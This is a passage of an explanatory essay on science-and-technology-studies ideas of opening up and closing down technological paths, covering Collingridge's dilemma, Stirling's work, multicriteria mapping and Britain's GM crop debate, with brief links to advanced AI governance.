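# Opening up versus closing down technological paths: the dispute over emerging technologies and what it means for advanced AI

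## What it means to open up or close down a technology

Governments, firms and research funders make choices about a new technology long before anyone knows what it will become. They fund some lines of work and not others, write standards and safety rules, grant patents, build infrastructure and occasionally ban something. Researchers in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other, say that such choices open up a technology when they keep several directions of development in view or in progress, and close it down when they settle on one direction or shut one off. People have argued about which to do, and when, for nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops. They are now arguing about it for advanced artificial intelligence, where some want many ways of building AI to compete and others want governments to rule out the most dangerous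 ones early.

The terms "opening up" and "closing down" come mainly from the work of Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex. They are less simple than they sound, because people apply them to things as different as an expert committee's report, a research budget and a law.

### Direction as well as speed

Stirling (2012) argues in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that technological change branches continually, and that people choose a direction at each branch whether or not they notice. Public debate often treats a technology instead as a single road on which a society goes faster or slower. Stirling criticizes one example, the phrase "race to advance technology", which Lord Broers used in his BBC Reith lectures while president of the Royal Academy of Engineering. Stirling's *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality*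 (2024) makes the same point by likening innovation to a vector in physics, which has a magnitude and a direction, rather than a scalar, which has only a magnitude. A trajectory, or path, is one of several such directions that could serve the same purpose.

Seed breeding is the clearest example. Breeders can cross two inbred lines to make hybrids, which yield well for a season but do not breed true, so farmers buy fresh seed every year. They can make transgenic plants by inserting a gene from another species, or cisgenic plants by using similar techniques within a species or between close relatives. They can use marker-assisted breeding, which relies on ordinary crossing but selects seedlings by their DNA. They can work on apomixis, asexual reproduction through seed, which would let a farmer select a good plant and keep sowing copies of it. Or they can use participatory breeding, in which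 farmers help choose and develop the varieties.

Large seed companies have put most of their effort into hybrids and transgenics. Stirling (2014) argues in *Towards Innovation Democracy?* that they do so because, in a global market, they profit most from seed that carries intellectual property or ties the farmer into a supply chain. Transgenic crops do both, he explains, because an inserted gene can make the plant patentable, which brings in royalties, and companies often engineer a crop to tolerate their own brand of herbicide, which sells more herbicide. Apomixis is less attractive commercially because farmers who can copy good seed have less reason to buy more.

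None of this proves that the neglected methods would have fed more people for the same money, and Stirling claims only that they are biologically feasible and potentially viable. He has a good example in the flood-tolerant "scuba rice" that British officials cited as a success of publicly funded crop research. Breeders developed it through marker-assisted backcrossing, in which they cross a plant that has the desired trait with an established variety, then cross the offspring back to that variety over several generations, using DNA markers to make sure the trait survives. So at least one highly valued trait did not need a transgene, though plant scientists would have to determine whether the same is true of most traits.

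Defining the purpose more broadly adds paths to the list. If the aim is to feed people rather than just improve seed, then intercropping, better grain storage, land reform and eating less meat all become alternatives to a new crop variety, and Stirling counts these as innovations too. Someone who asks whether a GM crop is safe enough to sell won't compare it with better grain storage. The choice of question, options and methods shapes what a study can find, an effect called framing.

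### The dilemma of control

Choosing a direction for a technology is hard partly because its consequences show late. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University, gave the classic statement of this difficulty, known as the dilemma of control, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

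Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used as coolants and aerosol propellants, fit the description. They seemed inert and harmless. By the time scientists recognised the damage to the ozone layer, refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them. Other cases fit less well. With fuel additives, the knowledge came in time but did not help. Fuel companies promoted lead additives over alcohol-based ones although, as Stirling notes, people knew very early that the alcohol-based products did less harm.

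The dilemma has two parts, one about knowledge and one about the difficulty of changing course. The second depends on lock-in, the state in which leaving a path has become very difficult even if another would have been better. Collingridge thought control was still possible, and recommended keeping options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes people can detect and easily correct. But the dilemma does not by itself support either opening up or closing down. Someone who worries most about acting in ignorance will want to wait and learn, while someone who worries most about lock-in will want to act, perhaps drastically, before change becomes difficult.

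### Advice and decision

Stirling (2008), in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, distinguishes appraisal from commitment, two activities that people usually conflate. Appraisal is everything that informs a choice about a technology, including risk assessments, cost–benefit studies, expert advice and public debate. Commitment is the choice itself, made through money, law, infrastructure or deployment. A closed appraisal gives the decision-maker one recommendation, while an open one gives several defensible courses of action and the conditions under which each would be best. Opening up commitment means keeping several paths in development, and closing it down means settling on one path or shutting one off.

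Stirling (2005) argues in *Opening up or closing down?* that expert analysis and public participation can each open up or close down a technology. A sponsor can frame a citizens' panel as easily as a cost–benefit analysis, and can use either one to justify a decision already made. Levidow (2022) describes this kind of framing in participatory assessments of farm biotechnology. The organisers drew boundaries between biotechnology and its alternatives, between scientific and policy issues, and between the roles of experts and lay people. Some participants challenged these boundaries and reopened the issues. According to Levidow, the exercises made governments somewhat more accountable for their regulatory criteria, but not for their choice of which innovations to pursue.

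Another distinction is between what goes into an appraisal and what comes out. It appears in *Empowering Designs* (2007), and *Broadening out and opening up technology assessment* (Ely, Van Zwanenberg and Stirling, 2014) defines its terms most fully. Breadth is the range of people, issues and options that go in, and openness is a property of what comes out. A closed output would be "we recommend option A". An open output might be that some options look bad on any view, while option B is preferable under value judgement X and option C under value judgement Y. Stirling calls such advice "plural and conditional".

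Work on maize in Kenya produced a finding of this kind. Researchers from the STEPS Centre, which studies sustainable development, began by asking whether farmers should use local, hybrid or GM seeds. According to the centre's *Exploring pathways to sustainable agriculture and food systems*, the answer depended on a household's wealth, whether it had labour at home, age, gender, occupation, and what people liked to eat, so no single recommendation would have suited everyone.

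One formal method is multicriteria mapping, in which each participant scores a set of options against criteria and weights the criteria by importance. The analyst then works out how each person's ranking depends on those judgements and presents the rankings side by side without averaging them. In 1999 the consumer goods company Unilever paid for Stirling and colleagues to do this with leading science advisers on GM crops. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) says civil servants warned him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" to policy, but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out when she finally saw them. His account covers only one minister's reaction, and he had brought her the study himself. The civil servants' complaint deserves more weight than he gives it, because conditional advice leaves the hardest part of the work to the minister.

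A broad appraisal can still close down a debate. The Danish Board of Technology, an agency that served the Danish parliament, pioneered the consensus conference in the late 1980s. *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the board recruited about 15 lay people who roughly reflected the country's population, took them through a programme of reading and discussion, and put them in a public forum with a balanced set of experts and interested parties. The appraisal was broad by most standards, but the panel then worked towards a joint statement, and a reader who sees only what the 15 people agreed on learns little about where they differed or why. Stirling has this sort of exercise in mind when he complains that public engagement aimed at "consensus or settled verdicts" can narrow a debate as much as any technical risk assessment.

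Opening up a technology does not mean leaving decisions open for ever. Stirling (2009) points out in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!* that no society can follow every feasible path, because some crowd out others. In *Towards Innovation Democracy?*, he writes that even the best path needs "some closing down" in standards, regulations and practices before it can succeed. Ely and colleagues reject the idea that open advice means paralysis, or that anything goes. An option that looks bad under every reasonable assumption can be rejected, and on firmer grounds than if one committee had rejected it under one set of assumptions.

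The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee shows that open advice is compatible with a firm decision. It must set one interest rate, but its reports also give individual members' contrasting recommendations and the reasons for them. Stirling asks why this is not normal in science advice. Openness is easier with interest rates, which the committee can change at a later meeting, than with the release of an organism, which nobody can reverse. A closer parallel is the British government's 2003 science review of GM crops, on which Stirling sat. The review set out gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and observers described the result as neither a red nor a green light. Stirling reports that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side stood to lose everything. He also reports that someone covertly tried to damage his career during the process, and that nobody had repeated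 the exercise by the time he wrote.

### Four states of knowledge

Stirling argues that whether advice should be open depends on what the advisers know. He sorts their knowledge by how confident they are about which outcomes are possible and what those outcomes mean, and by how confident they are about the probabilities.

| | Confident about probabilities | Not confident about probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
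| Confident about outcomes | Risk (road accidents) | Uncertainty (new nanomaterials) |
| Not confident about outcomes | Ambiguity (harm from GM crops) | Ignorance (BSE in its early years) |

Risk is the easiest case to analyze. If each possible outcome *i* has a known probability *pᵢ* and a known magnitude *mᵢ*, an analyst can multiply the two and add up the results, Σ *pᵢmᵢ*, to get each option's expected value, then choose the option with the best value. This works fairly well for road and airline safety, because there are long records of accidents and next year will probably resemble last year.

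Under uncertainty, in the strict sense that the economist Frank Knight gave the word in 1921, analysts can list the outcomes but have no firm basis for the probabilities. Regulators of a new nanomaterial may know which injuries to look for but have no record from which to estimate how often they will occur. Different reasonable guesses then produce different totals and may change which option ranks first. Estimates can vary widely even in a mature field, as Stirling showed by compiling 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported a tiny margin of error or none, yet results across the whole set differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

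Ambiguity concerns the outcomes themselves, and it can persist after they have happened. People who disagree about GM crops often disagree about which harms matter, rather than how likely a particular harm is. One person is worried about human health, another about the loss of rural livelihoods, and another about corporate control of seed. More data on health effects will not change the mind of someone who is worried about corporate control.

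Ignorance means that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. When BSE, or "mad cow disease", first appeared in British cattle, regulators had not thought of the ways it would turn out to spread, so they had not rated them even as improbable. As with CFCs, the first warnings came from outside formal risk assessment.

On this scheme, a single definitive recommendation can be honest only under risk. The argument claims slightly too much in two places. Some statisticians reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty, since anyone can always state a degree of belief as a probability. Stirling accepts that anyone can do this, but denies that many people's beliefs yield one objective figure. That is a good reply to a committee that publishes its number as the scientific answer, but it has less force against a minister who must decide within days and sensibly uses her own best guess.

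For ambiguity, Stirling relies on Kenneth Arrow's theorem in rational choice theory, which shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a few modest conditions for every possible set of rankings. He concludes that definitive science-based decisions are a contradiction in terms under ambiguity. But the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every pattern of disagreement. In a particular dispute, the parties' rankings may still agree enough to single out an answer.

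Stirling acknowledges that how people regard a body of knowledge is subjective, so an outsider can't objectively assign it to one of the four states. A company may see ordinary risk where its critics see ignorance. They can use the scheme to describe their disagreement, but not to resolve it.

### Three things that can be open or closed

Using "open" without saying what is open causes a good deal of confusion. The word can apply to the advice, in the sense just described, to the technical paths that people are actually able to pursue, or to the government's legal authority, information and practical means to change course later. A single measure can open one of these and close another.

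| Measure | Advice | Technical paths | Government's powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisers publish several options with their conditions | Opens | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Ministers ban transgenic crops by an order they can revoke | No direct effect | Closes one, may help others | Stay open |
| A state joins a treaty that bans transgenic crops | No direct effect | Closes one more firmly | Narrow |
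| A government promises developers ten years without new rules | No direct effect | Stay open | Close for ten years |

The treaty and the promise in the last two rows have opposite effects on technical paths, but both limit what the government can decide later. A moratorium, which is a halt meant to end at a date or when stated conditions are met, closes a path for a while and usually leaves the government free to decide again. An "open-weight" release, which publishes an AI model's trained parameters for anyone to download, gives many more people a path to work on, and no authority can recall the copies. Even a plain ban can open paths, since Stirling observes that precaution that inhibits one path inevitably favours another. A halt to transgenic crops, for example, might send money and talent into marker-assisted breeding, or into nothing useful.

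Advice can also close down without other changes. In 1995 the United States Congress cut off funding for its Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied the likely effects of new technologies for legislators since 1972. The vote left Congress with less advice to draw on when regulating technologies, but it did not outlaw any technology or repeal any power to regulate one.

In *Unlocking participation*, a doctoral thesis with case studies on neuroenhancement, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, Fuchs (2024) treats opening up and closing down as interrelated. This seems right, and it explains why almost everyone in these disputes can claim to be preserving options. A firm that wants no new rules is preserving its own options among technical paths, while a regulator that wants a pause is preserving the state's option to decide later. Stirling warns that even diversity, the quality he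 most wants from research funding, can be used as a cover for special interests. A powerful industry can argue that "we must do everything" when it means that the public should pay for the technology it favours. The claim to be keeping options open therefore means little unless the speaker says which options they are and who holds them.

### The four positions

Those who favour plural paths, Stirling among them, want broad and open appraisal and serious support for several directions at once, so that no single one crowds out the rest by default. Advocates of free development want developers to experiment without first asking permission and governments to deal with harms as they appear. Advocates of free development with a prepared state would leave developers just as free for now, but would have governments build the expertise, monitoring and legal powers to step in quickly. Advocates of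 early closure think a few paths are so dangerous, or so hard to leave once taken, that governments should close them before anyone has gone far along them.

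## The case for keeping several paths open

Advocates of plural paths expect governments, firms and experts to make serious mistakes about new technologies, and they doubt that better forecasting will prevent most of these mistakes. They therefore prefer technologies whose failure a society can recover from. Collingridge worked out what this means for engineering and investment. Stirling adds the political argument that powerful organisations narrow the choice of technologies long before any public decision. Both mainly want to protect the ability of people outside the leading firms and ministries to get a different technology later, or to stop paying for one that has failed.

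### Technologies that are cheap to get wrong

Collingridge preferred decisions whose mistakes are easy to find and correct. This view owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by finding their errors rather than by proving themselves right. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers on responsible innovation usually cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect most of the quite specific remedies he proposed.

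He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. A town can redraw a bad bus route for the price of new signs and timetables, but a metro tunnel dug in the wrong place has a very high control cost. He also wanted decisions to be insensitive to error, meaning that people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and that the mistake leaves them not much worse off than the correct choice would have. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he recommended the option with low fixed costs, because that limits the money lost if the decision is wrong.

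Four features of a technology are signs of likely trouble. A long lead time means that builders must commit years before they learn whether they were right. Large units mean few trials, each of them expensive. Capital intensity means that most of the money is spent before operation begins. Dependence on specialised infrastructure leaves owners with equipment and facilities that are hard to use for anything else. Collingridge applied this list to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. He preferred systems made up of many small units, which operators can add or replace a few at a time.

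The obvious cost of this advice is lost economies of scale, a trade-off Collingridge accepted. Big plants are often cheaper per unit of output, so a country that builds small ones will often pay more for the same capacity. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one large power station costs £100 million, and ten small ones with the same total capacity cost £12 million each, or £120 million together. If demand turns out to be half what planners expected, the country that builds small can stop after five stations, having spent £60 million, while the country that built big has still spent £100 million. If the probability of low demand is *p*, building small costs an average of 120 − 60*p* million pounds, which is less than £100 million whenever *p* is above one third. Someone who is nearly sure that demand will be high should therefore build big. Collingridge's advice is most persuasive where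 forecasts have a poor record, and it saves money only if planners stop building when demand proves low.

Being able to stop a technology is of limited use without an alternative, so Collingridge also wanted several technical options in development at once. Competition does not guarantee this. When a whole industry expects one technology to win, firms compete to perfect it and neglect the others, and countries can do the same. Genus and Stirling infer from his work that the state should help to generate and preserve alternatives rather than lavish subsidies and tax allowances on one favourite. But five underfunded programmes may all fail, leaving a society with less choice than two that work.

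Collingridge's broadest rule was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps. He drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued for small changes to existing arrangements, with the people affected continually adjusting to one another and so catching the worst mistakes of central planning. This is hard to accept as an absolute rule, because some projects, such as railway tunnels, are useless until they are finished, and a country that refused them all would give up some very good ones. The rule works better as a presumption that requires advocates of an all-or-nothing project to show why smaller steps won't do.

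He was vaguer about who should take part. Learning by trial and error, he wrote, "requires mutual co-ordination between disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". But as Genus and Stirling note, he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups would get a hearing. The veto is a particular problem because the owners of existing power stations could use it to block whatever might replace them, just as neighbours could use it to block a proposed station.

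### The hedging circle

A society can lose options without anyone intending it. Collingridge's example, which he called the hedging circle, comes from electricity planning. Planners do not know how much electricity people will want in ten years. They want above all to avoid a shortage, so they forecast generously. Large central power stations take years to build, so the utility must order them based on the forecast. Once the stations are running, electricity is plentiful and consumers adjust, perhaps by installing electric heating. Demand rises, the generous forecast looks correct, and the planners make the next one in the same way.

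Suppose demand could end up anywhere between 100 and 140 units. The utility builds enough for 140, and demand reaches 130. A critic who forecast 110 now looks wrong, although demand might have been 110 if the utility had built for that and helped people insulate their houses. Nobody sees that outcome, so the planners can go on for decades without learning that their forecasts partly cause the demand.

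The circle also distorts comparisons between technologies. If planners count only failure to meet the forecast as an error, another large station looks safe, while energy efficiency and small local plants look risky. Genus and Stirling write that later thinking and experience have shown this to be a fallacy. The fear of shortage is reasonable, since blackouts do real damage. But planners who could add capacity within a year or two would not have to guess so far ahead, which is a reason to value short lead times even when the plants cost more.

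### How incumbents narrow the choice

Nobody in the hedging circle needs bad motives, but Stirling thinks that interests matter too, and that incumbents, the organisations already strongest in a field, do much of the narrowing. Stirling writes that the energy options with the most support are those that earn the best returns on existing infrastructure and supply chains, and that medical research favours the illnesses of the rich over those of the poor, and treatment over prevention. Money then brings experts and data to the favoured path. By the time a regulator has to decide, there may be only one well-developed proposal, and the regulator asks whether it is safe enough.

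Public funding does not automatically correct this. Military research is the largest area of public spending on research and innovation, both in Britain and worldwide. Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018), in *Which way?*, add that it is often surprisingly hard to find out how much money goes to each path, so voters can't easily object to the balance. They are also sceptical of the usual defence that military work produces civilian spin-offs, because a spin-off can still be shaped by its original purpose. Their example is civil nuclear power, whose design traditions they trace to military priorities.

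Stirling wants people to ask "which way?", "who says?" and "why?" as well as "how fast?" When politicians talk about forging ahead or falling behind, they take the direction for granted, and anyone who objects to it sounds opposed to science in general. A country that wins such a race may also regret it. One of Stirling's examples is asbestos, whose harms people recognised late, at great expense to the firms and economies that had stayed with it.

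The findings of even a careful scientific study can depend on which question the researchers choose. Mayer and Stirling (2004), in *GM crops: good or bad?*, discuss Britain's farm-scale evaluations, field trials of crops engineered to survive a herbicide. Researchers compared wildlife in fields of these crops with wildlife in fields of conventional varieties, and found significant harm with GM beet and spring oilseed rape but a benefit with GM maize. Some scientists objected that the researchers should have compared the GM plants with conventionally bred plants that also tolerate herbicide, which would have shown whether the genetic modification itself did harm, apart from the change in weedkiller. The researchers' actual comparison shows what might happen to farmland if farmers switch to the crop. Both comparisons are legitimate, and no experiment can determine which one a regulator ought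 to want. The maize result also suggests that asking a wider question does not always favour a technology's opponents.

Collingridge also worried that experts tend to be too optimistic when they serve large organisations and governments, which commission much of the expertise on technology. A few people can also dominate a field. In the 1930s Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead, produced the findings behind a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong in scientists arguing for a policy, but he objected to arrangements that left one side without money or protected key facts from criticism.

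Firms may concentrate on a path because it is the most promising one, and some alternatives deserve to be neglected. This could explain much of the pattern that Stirling describes. Spending figures cannot show whether it does, because they would look much the same either way. It would be more informative to have people with different interests judge the neglected options and the favoured one on the same terms. Stirling developed multicriteria mapping partly for this purpose.

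### How multicriteria mapping works

Before any interviews, the researchers choose a "focal goal" that people on all sides share and a set of core options that covers the main ways of reaching it. *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) sets out five steps for each participant, which take about two to three hours including the introduction and closing discussion.

1. The participant goes through the core options and can add others.
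2. The participant chooses the criteria for judging them, such as safety, cost or effects on wildlife. Someone who refuses to trade a consideration off against the rest can enter it as a principle instead.
3. The participant scores every option under every criterion. Each score is a pair, one pessimistic and one optimistic, and the interviewer records the reasons for both. This is the longest step, at 60 to 90 minutes.
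4. The participant weights the criteria by importance.
5. The participant looks at the resulting ranking, and can return to any earlier step and change it.

The third and fourth steps separate two kinds of judgement that people often confuse. Scores record how well the participant thinks an option would perform on each criterion, and weights record how much the participant cares about each criterion. The analyst multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results to get the option's total.

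Suppose an evaluator gives safety a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3, and scores two options out of 100 on each, with cheaper options scoring higher on cost. Option A is cheap, but the evaluator is very unsure how safe it is. Option B is more expensive but more predictable.

| | Safety score | Cost score | Lowest total | Midpoint | Highest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 40 to 90 | 80 | 52 | 69.5 | 87 |
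| Option B | 60 to 70 | 50 | 57 | 60.5 | 64 |

A's lowest total, for instance, is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52. An adviser who reported only the midpoints would recommend A, but the ranges show that A can also come last, because its lowest total is below B's entire range. This happens if A's safety score is below about 47.

The result also depends on the weights. An evaluator who weighted safety and cost equally would get totals of 60 to 85 for A and 55 to 60 for B, and so could choose A without first finding out how safe it is. An adviser might therefore usefully tell a minister that A is the better choice for anyone who cares about cost at least as much as safety, and that anyone who cares more about safety should first examine the pessimistic estimate closely. This advice takes the "plural and conditional" form that Stirling recommends, and it also helps the minister see which research would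 be worth paying for.

After the interviews, the analysts group participants with similar outlooks. They show the uncertainty within each group separately from the disagreement between groups. Coburn and colleagues consider the participants' recorded reasons at least as important as the numbers.

A participant who wants A approved can give it a dishonestly narrow range, and the arithmetic does not prevent this. Other people can at least use the written reasons to challenge the score. The researchers also keep a good deal of power, because they choose the goal, the core options and whom to interview.

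### What the mappings found

Stirling worked with Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, a group that monitors genetic technologies, on the GM study that Unilever paid for. They published it as *Rethinking risk* (1999) after consulting Green Alliance and other environmental and consumer organisations. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, they interviewed twelve leading figures from GM firms, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, university institutes and environmental organisations. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001) describes how the interviewees compared GM and non-GM ways of growing oilseed rape.

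Official scientific advisory committees usually stress what their members agree on, but the members Stirling and Mayer interviewed held radically different views about which issues belonged in the assessment, how to describe them and which mattered most. Stirling and Mayer also argue that existing regulatory procedures leave out many possible effects of a GM crop. They interviewed only twelve people, picked to cover a range of opinion, so the study can show that these differences exist but not how common each view is among scientists or the public.

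A later mapping gives more direct evidence on whether some options are neglected for good reason. In 2012 Jason Chilvers, Rob Bellamy and colleagues at the University of East Anglia applied the method to climate engineering, meaning large-scale intervention to counter global warming. Earlier assessments had mostly compared such schemes with one another. The East Anglia team added ordinary ways of cutting emissions, such as renewable energy and lower-carbon living, and asked specialists and panels of citizens to judge all the options. The participants were very uncertain and disagreed a good deal, but the ordinary measures consistently did better.

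So widening the list of options changed the results, as Stirling would predict. Research on climate engineering may still be worth funding, because many of its supporters want it as a supplement in case emissions cuts come too late, and ranking it against rival options does little to show whether it would be useful in that role.

These exercises also help answer the common complaint that open appraisal would lead to endless debate. Gail Davies and colleagues at University College London ran four citizens' panels of twelve people each on the shortage of kidneys for transplant, alongside a parallel process for experts. The panels took a few weeks, and some policies came out clearly ahead despite wide disagreement. A mapping can also be quick. At the pace Coburn and colleagues suggest, twelve interviews would take 22 to 38 hours, plus preparation and analysis, whereas a regulator may spend years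 on a contested product.

The complaint applies more strongly to decisions than to studies. Collingridge wanted people to keep scrutinising a technology for as long as debate remained possible, and to accept that they might sometimes have to reverse deep commitments. Investors who expect a reversal will demand a higher return or stay away, which may hurt small innovators more than large ones. A government can reduce this problem by setting in advance when it will review a decision and what evidence would change it, but it cannot remove the problem without giving up the power to reverse the decision.

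### Britain's GM debate

It is harder for advocates of plural paths to show that open appraisal changes what governments and firms do. Britain tested this on a large scale in 2003, when the government paid for GM Nation?, a national debate run by an independent board, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The debate's official objective, quoted in *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004), was to inform that decision by telling ministers about the range of public views, particularly at the grass roots. Alongside the debate, ministers commissioned the science review on which Stirling sat and a study of costs and benefits.

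Estimates of the number of local meetings range from 400 to 700, according to the Open University. People sent in about 37,000 feedback forms, and the website had almost 3 million hits. Because anyone could take part in these ways, people who already cared about GM crops were likely to be over-represented. The organisers therefore also set up ten small groups that excluded anyone with significant knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the debate.

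Just Food reported that the debate's organisers found little support for growing GM crops commercially soon, and that participants asked for delays of varying length so that researchers could identify and reduce the risks. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation? No thanks* (2003), the public wanted further trials, firm regulation and evidence of benefits to society as well as to producers. Many people suspected that the government had already made up its mind and that the debate was "only a camouflage".

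The GM companies rejected the result. According to Michael McCarthy in the New Zealand Herald, their trade body, the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, claimed its statistical analysis had identified nearly 80 per cent of the forms as the work of campaign groups. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the debate, disagreed. Even if the companies were right, more than 7,000 forms would remain, though these too came from people who chose to send them.

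The polling company MORI provided a better check by interviewing a nationally representative sample of 1,363 people between July and September 2003, as Ipsos reports in *GM Food*. Of these, 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term health effects of GM food, and 79 per cent wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. But 44 per cent also agreed that GM crops could bring future benefits for the environment, 45 per cent for consumers and 56 per cent for people in developing countries. The wider public shared the participants' caution, but many people also saw potential benefits, which someone who read only the calls for delay could easily miss.

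Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, called the debate a new way of engaging the public in policy-making and promised to reflect on it before responding, according to FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*. In March 2004 she announced that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape from the farm-scale evaluations but accept the GM maize under conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

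This decision matches the results of the field trials much more closely than the views expressed in the debate. Participants had asked for caution about GM crops in general, but the government rejected only the two crops whose cultivation had harmed wildlife in the trials and accepted the one that had not. Public hostility may have led ministers to attach stricter conditions to the maize, but we cannot know what they would have done without the debate. *The origins of the debate*, by the exercise's independent evaluators, concludes that, despite its imperfections, the exercise drew relatively large numbers of lay people into considered discussion of complex science and policy. That is an achievement in appraisal, even if the debate had little or no effect on the commitment.

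Yet the public did influence the decision by another route. Mayer and Stirling explain that the uproar over GM crops in the late 1990s forced the European Union to revise its rules on releasing GM organisms. The new rules required regulators to consider a crop's indirect effects, including changes in how farmers manage their fields. The farm-scale evaluations studied such effects, and the results counted against two of the three crops. On this evidence, advocates of plural paths should probably try to influence the questions that regulators must answer by law, since ministers can set aside a separate public debate.

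### Who issues the invitation

The organisers of a public debate can steer it. Stirling distinguishes three reasons for holding one. Some organisers hope wider participation will produce a better choice of technology. Others think people have a right to take part whatever the outcome. A third group has already settled on a product or policy and wants the public to accept it. This group can run a courteous, well-attended event and still leave the important choice off the agenda.

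Fuchs used documents, interviews and focus groups to examine how this happens in synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms. Her study compares three settings in which campaign and civic organisations might get involved. The first was a public protest against household products that might contain ingredients from synthetic biology in place of palm kernel oil. The protest led to the second, an invited discussion among companies, campaigners and other interested parties. The third was an exercise that its organisers held in the name of responsible innovation, before any products existed.

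The organisations engaged for different reasons in each setting. They cared most about having some power over how the issue was framed and about seeing a practical effect. They mostly stayed away when they thought the organisers had already framed the issue against their concerns. If an organiser then reports only that campaigners were invited but did not come, the report is accurate but omits the reason.

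Framing can also come from the participants. In discussions of neuroenhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve mental performance, Fuchs found that people made sense of an unfamiliar practice by comparing it with a familiar one. Even without new evidence, someone who compares it with drinking coffee will see a harmless routine, while someone who compares it with taking illegal drugs will see a crime. In her last case, the developers of a computer model for managing the risks of nanomaterials widened it to cover social and economic effects and brought in a range of contributors, but this put the tool in tension with what industrial users needed.

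Across the three cases, Fuchs distinguishes between the people who take part, the knowledge they bring and the values that shape the discussion. She finds that bringing in more people does not automatically widen the range of knowledge or values. Values matter most, because extra participants and evidence have no effect if organisers close off the question of what the technology is for. She also concludes that nobody can close such a dispute for good, because people go on disagreeing about values after the formal process ends. This weakens the complaint about endless debate, since an organiser who forces an early verdict may only move the argument elsewhere. But Fuchs studies how discussions open and close, so the cases are better evidence about appraisal than about decisions.

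Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) take the criticism of organisers further in *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*. They argue that most designers of public engagement assume that "the public" already exists with its opinions formed, and that a good method will measure those opinions. In their view, each exercise helps to create the public it reports on. GM Nation? fits this account well. It produced one public of people who cared enough to attend its open meetings and another, in its small groups, of people with little previous involvement. Neither was simply the British public, and the organisers' rules determined who belonged to each.

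Chilvers and Kearnes accept that decades of public participation exercises have often struggled to make science and innovation more responsive. They want organisers to examine their own framing, and researchers to look at protests, online campaigns and everyday uses of a technology alongside official events. This is a sensible way to find out what people think, but it makes failure harder to identify, because a minister who ignores one consultation can always point to participation elsewhere. The older test of whether the exercise affected the decision is crude, but it requires ministers to do more than listen.

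If organisers control the invited events, advocates of plural paths can put more hope in social movements, which take part uninvited. Stirling and colleagues argue that these movements have often redirected technology more than orderly policy debates have. They credit popular mobilisation and Victorian philanthropy with helping to bring about urban sewers, and marginal activist groups with pioneering renewable energy and sustainable agriculture, often against opposition from established scientific institutions. These examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and a fair count would include movements that backed a bad technology or obstructed a good one.

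Movements also differ in whether they widen or narrow the choice of technologies. The activists who pioneered renewable energy added an option that others could later adopt, whereas opponents of GM crops mostly tried to remove one.

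## The case for not restricting development yet

Campaigners who try to remove a technology, as many opponents of GM crops did, may be wrong about it, and the people who would have benefited may never learn what they missed. This worry is central to the case for leaving developers free. The case has two versions, which give governments quite different roles. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, wants officials not to intervene by default and to rely mostly on existing law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, also want few new restrictions on AI developers for now, but they want governments to spend heavily on preparing to intervene. Thierer mainly wants to protect developers' freedom to choose among technical paths, while Winter and Bullock also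 want to protect the state's ability to act later.

### Permissionless innovation

Thierer begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether the creators of a new technology must get officials' approval before they develop and release it. He thinks they should not have to unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm. This rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator, who has to show that a doubtful product is dangerous, whereas a strict licensing regime makes the developer show that it is safe. The difference matters because the side with the burden usually loses when evidence is thin.

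Thierer allows exceptions, such as government restrictions on possessing uranium and bazookas. He would consider precaution for harms that are highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he generally rejects it for harms that are improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. These criteria don't settle mixed cases, and much of the argument about advanced AI concerns a mixed case, an irreversible disaster whose probability and date people disagree about. Thierer would have regulators weigh costs against benefits, but they need probabilities to do this, so his method helps least in the states that Stirling calls uncertainty and ignorance.

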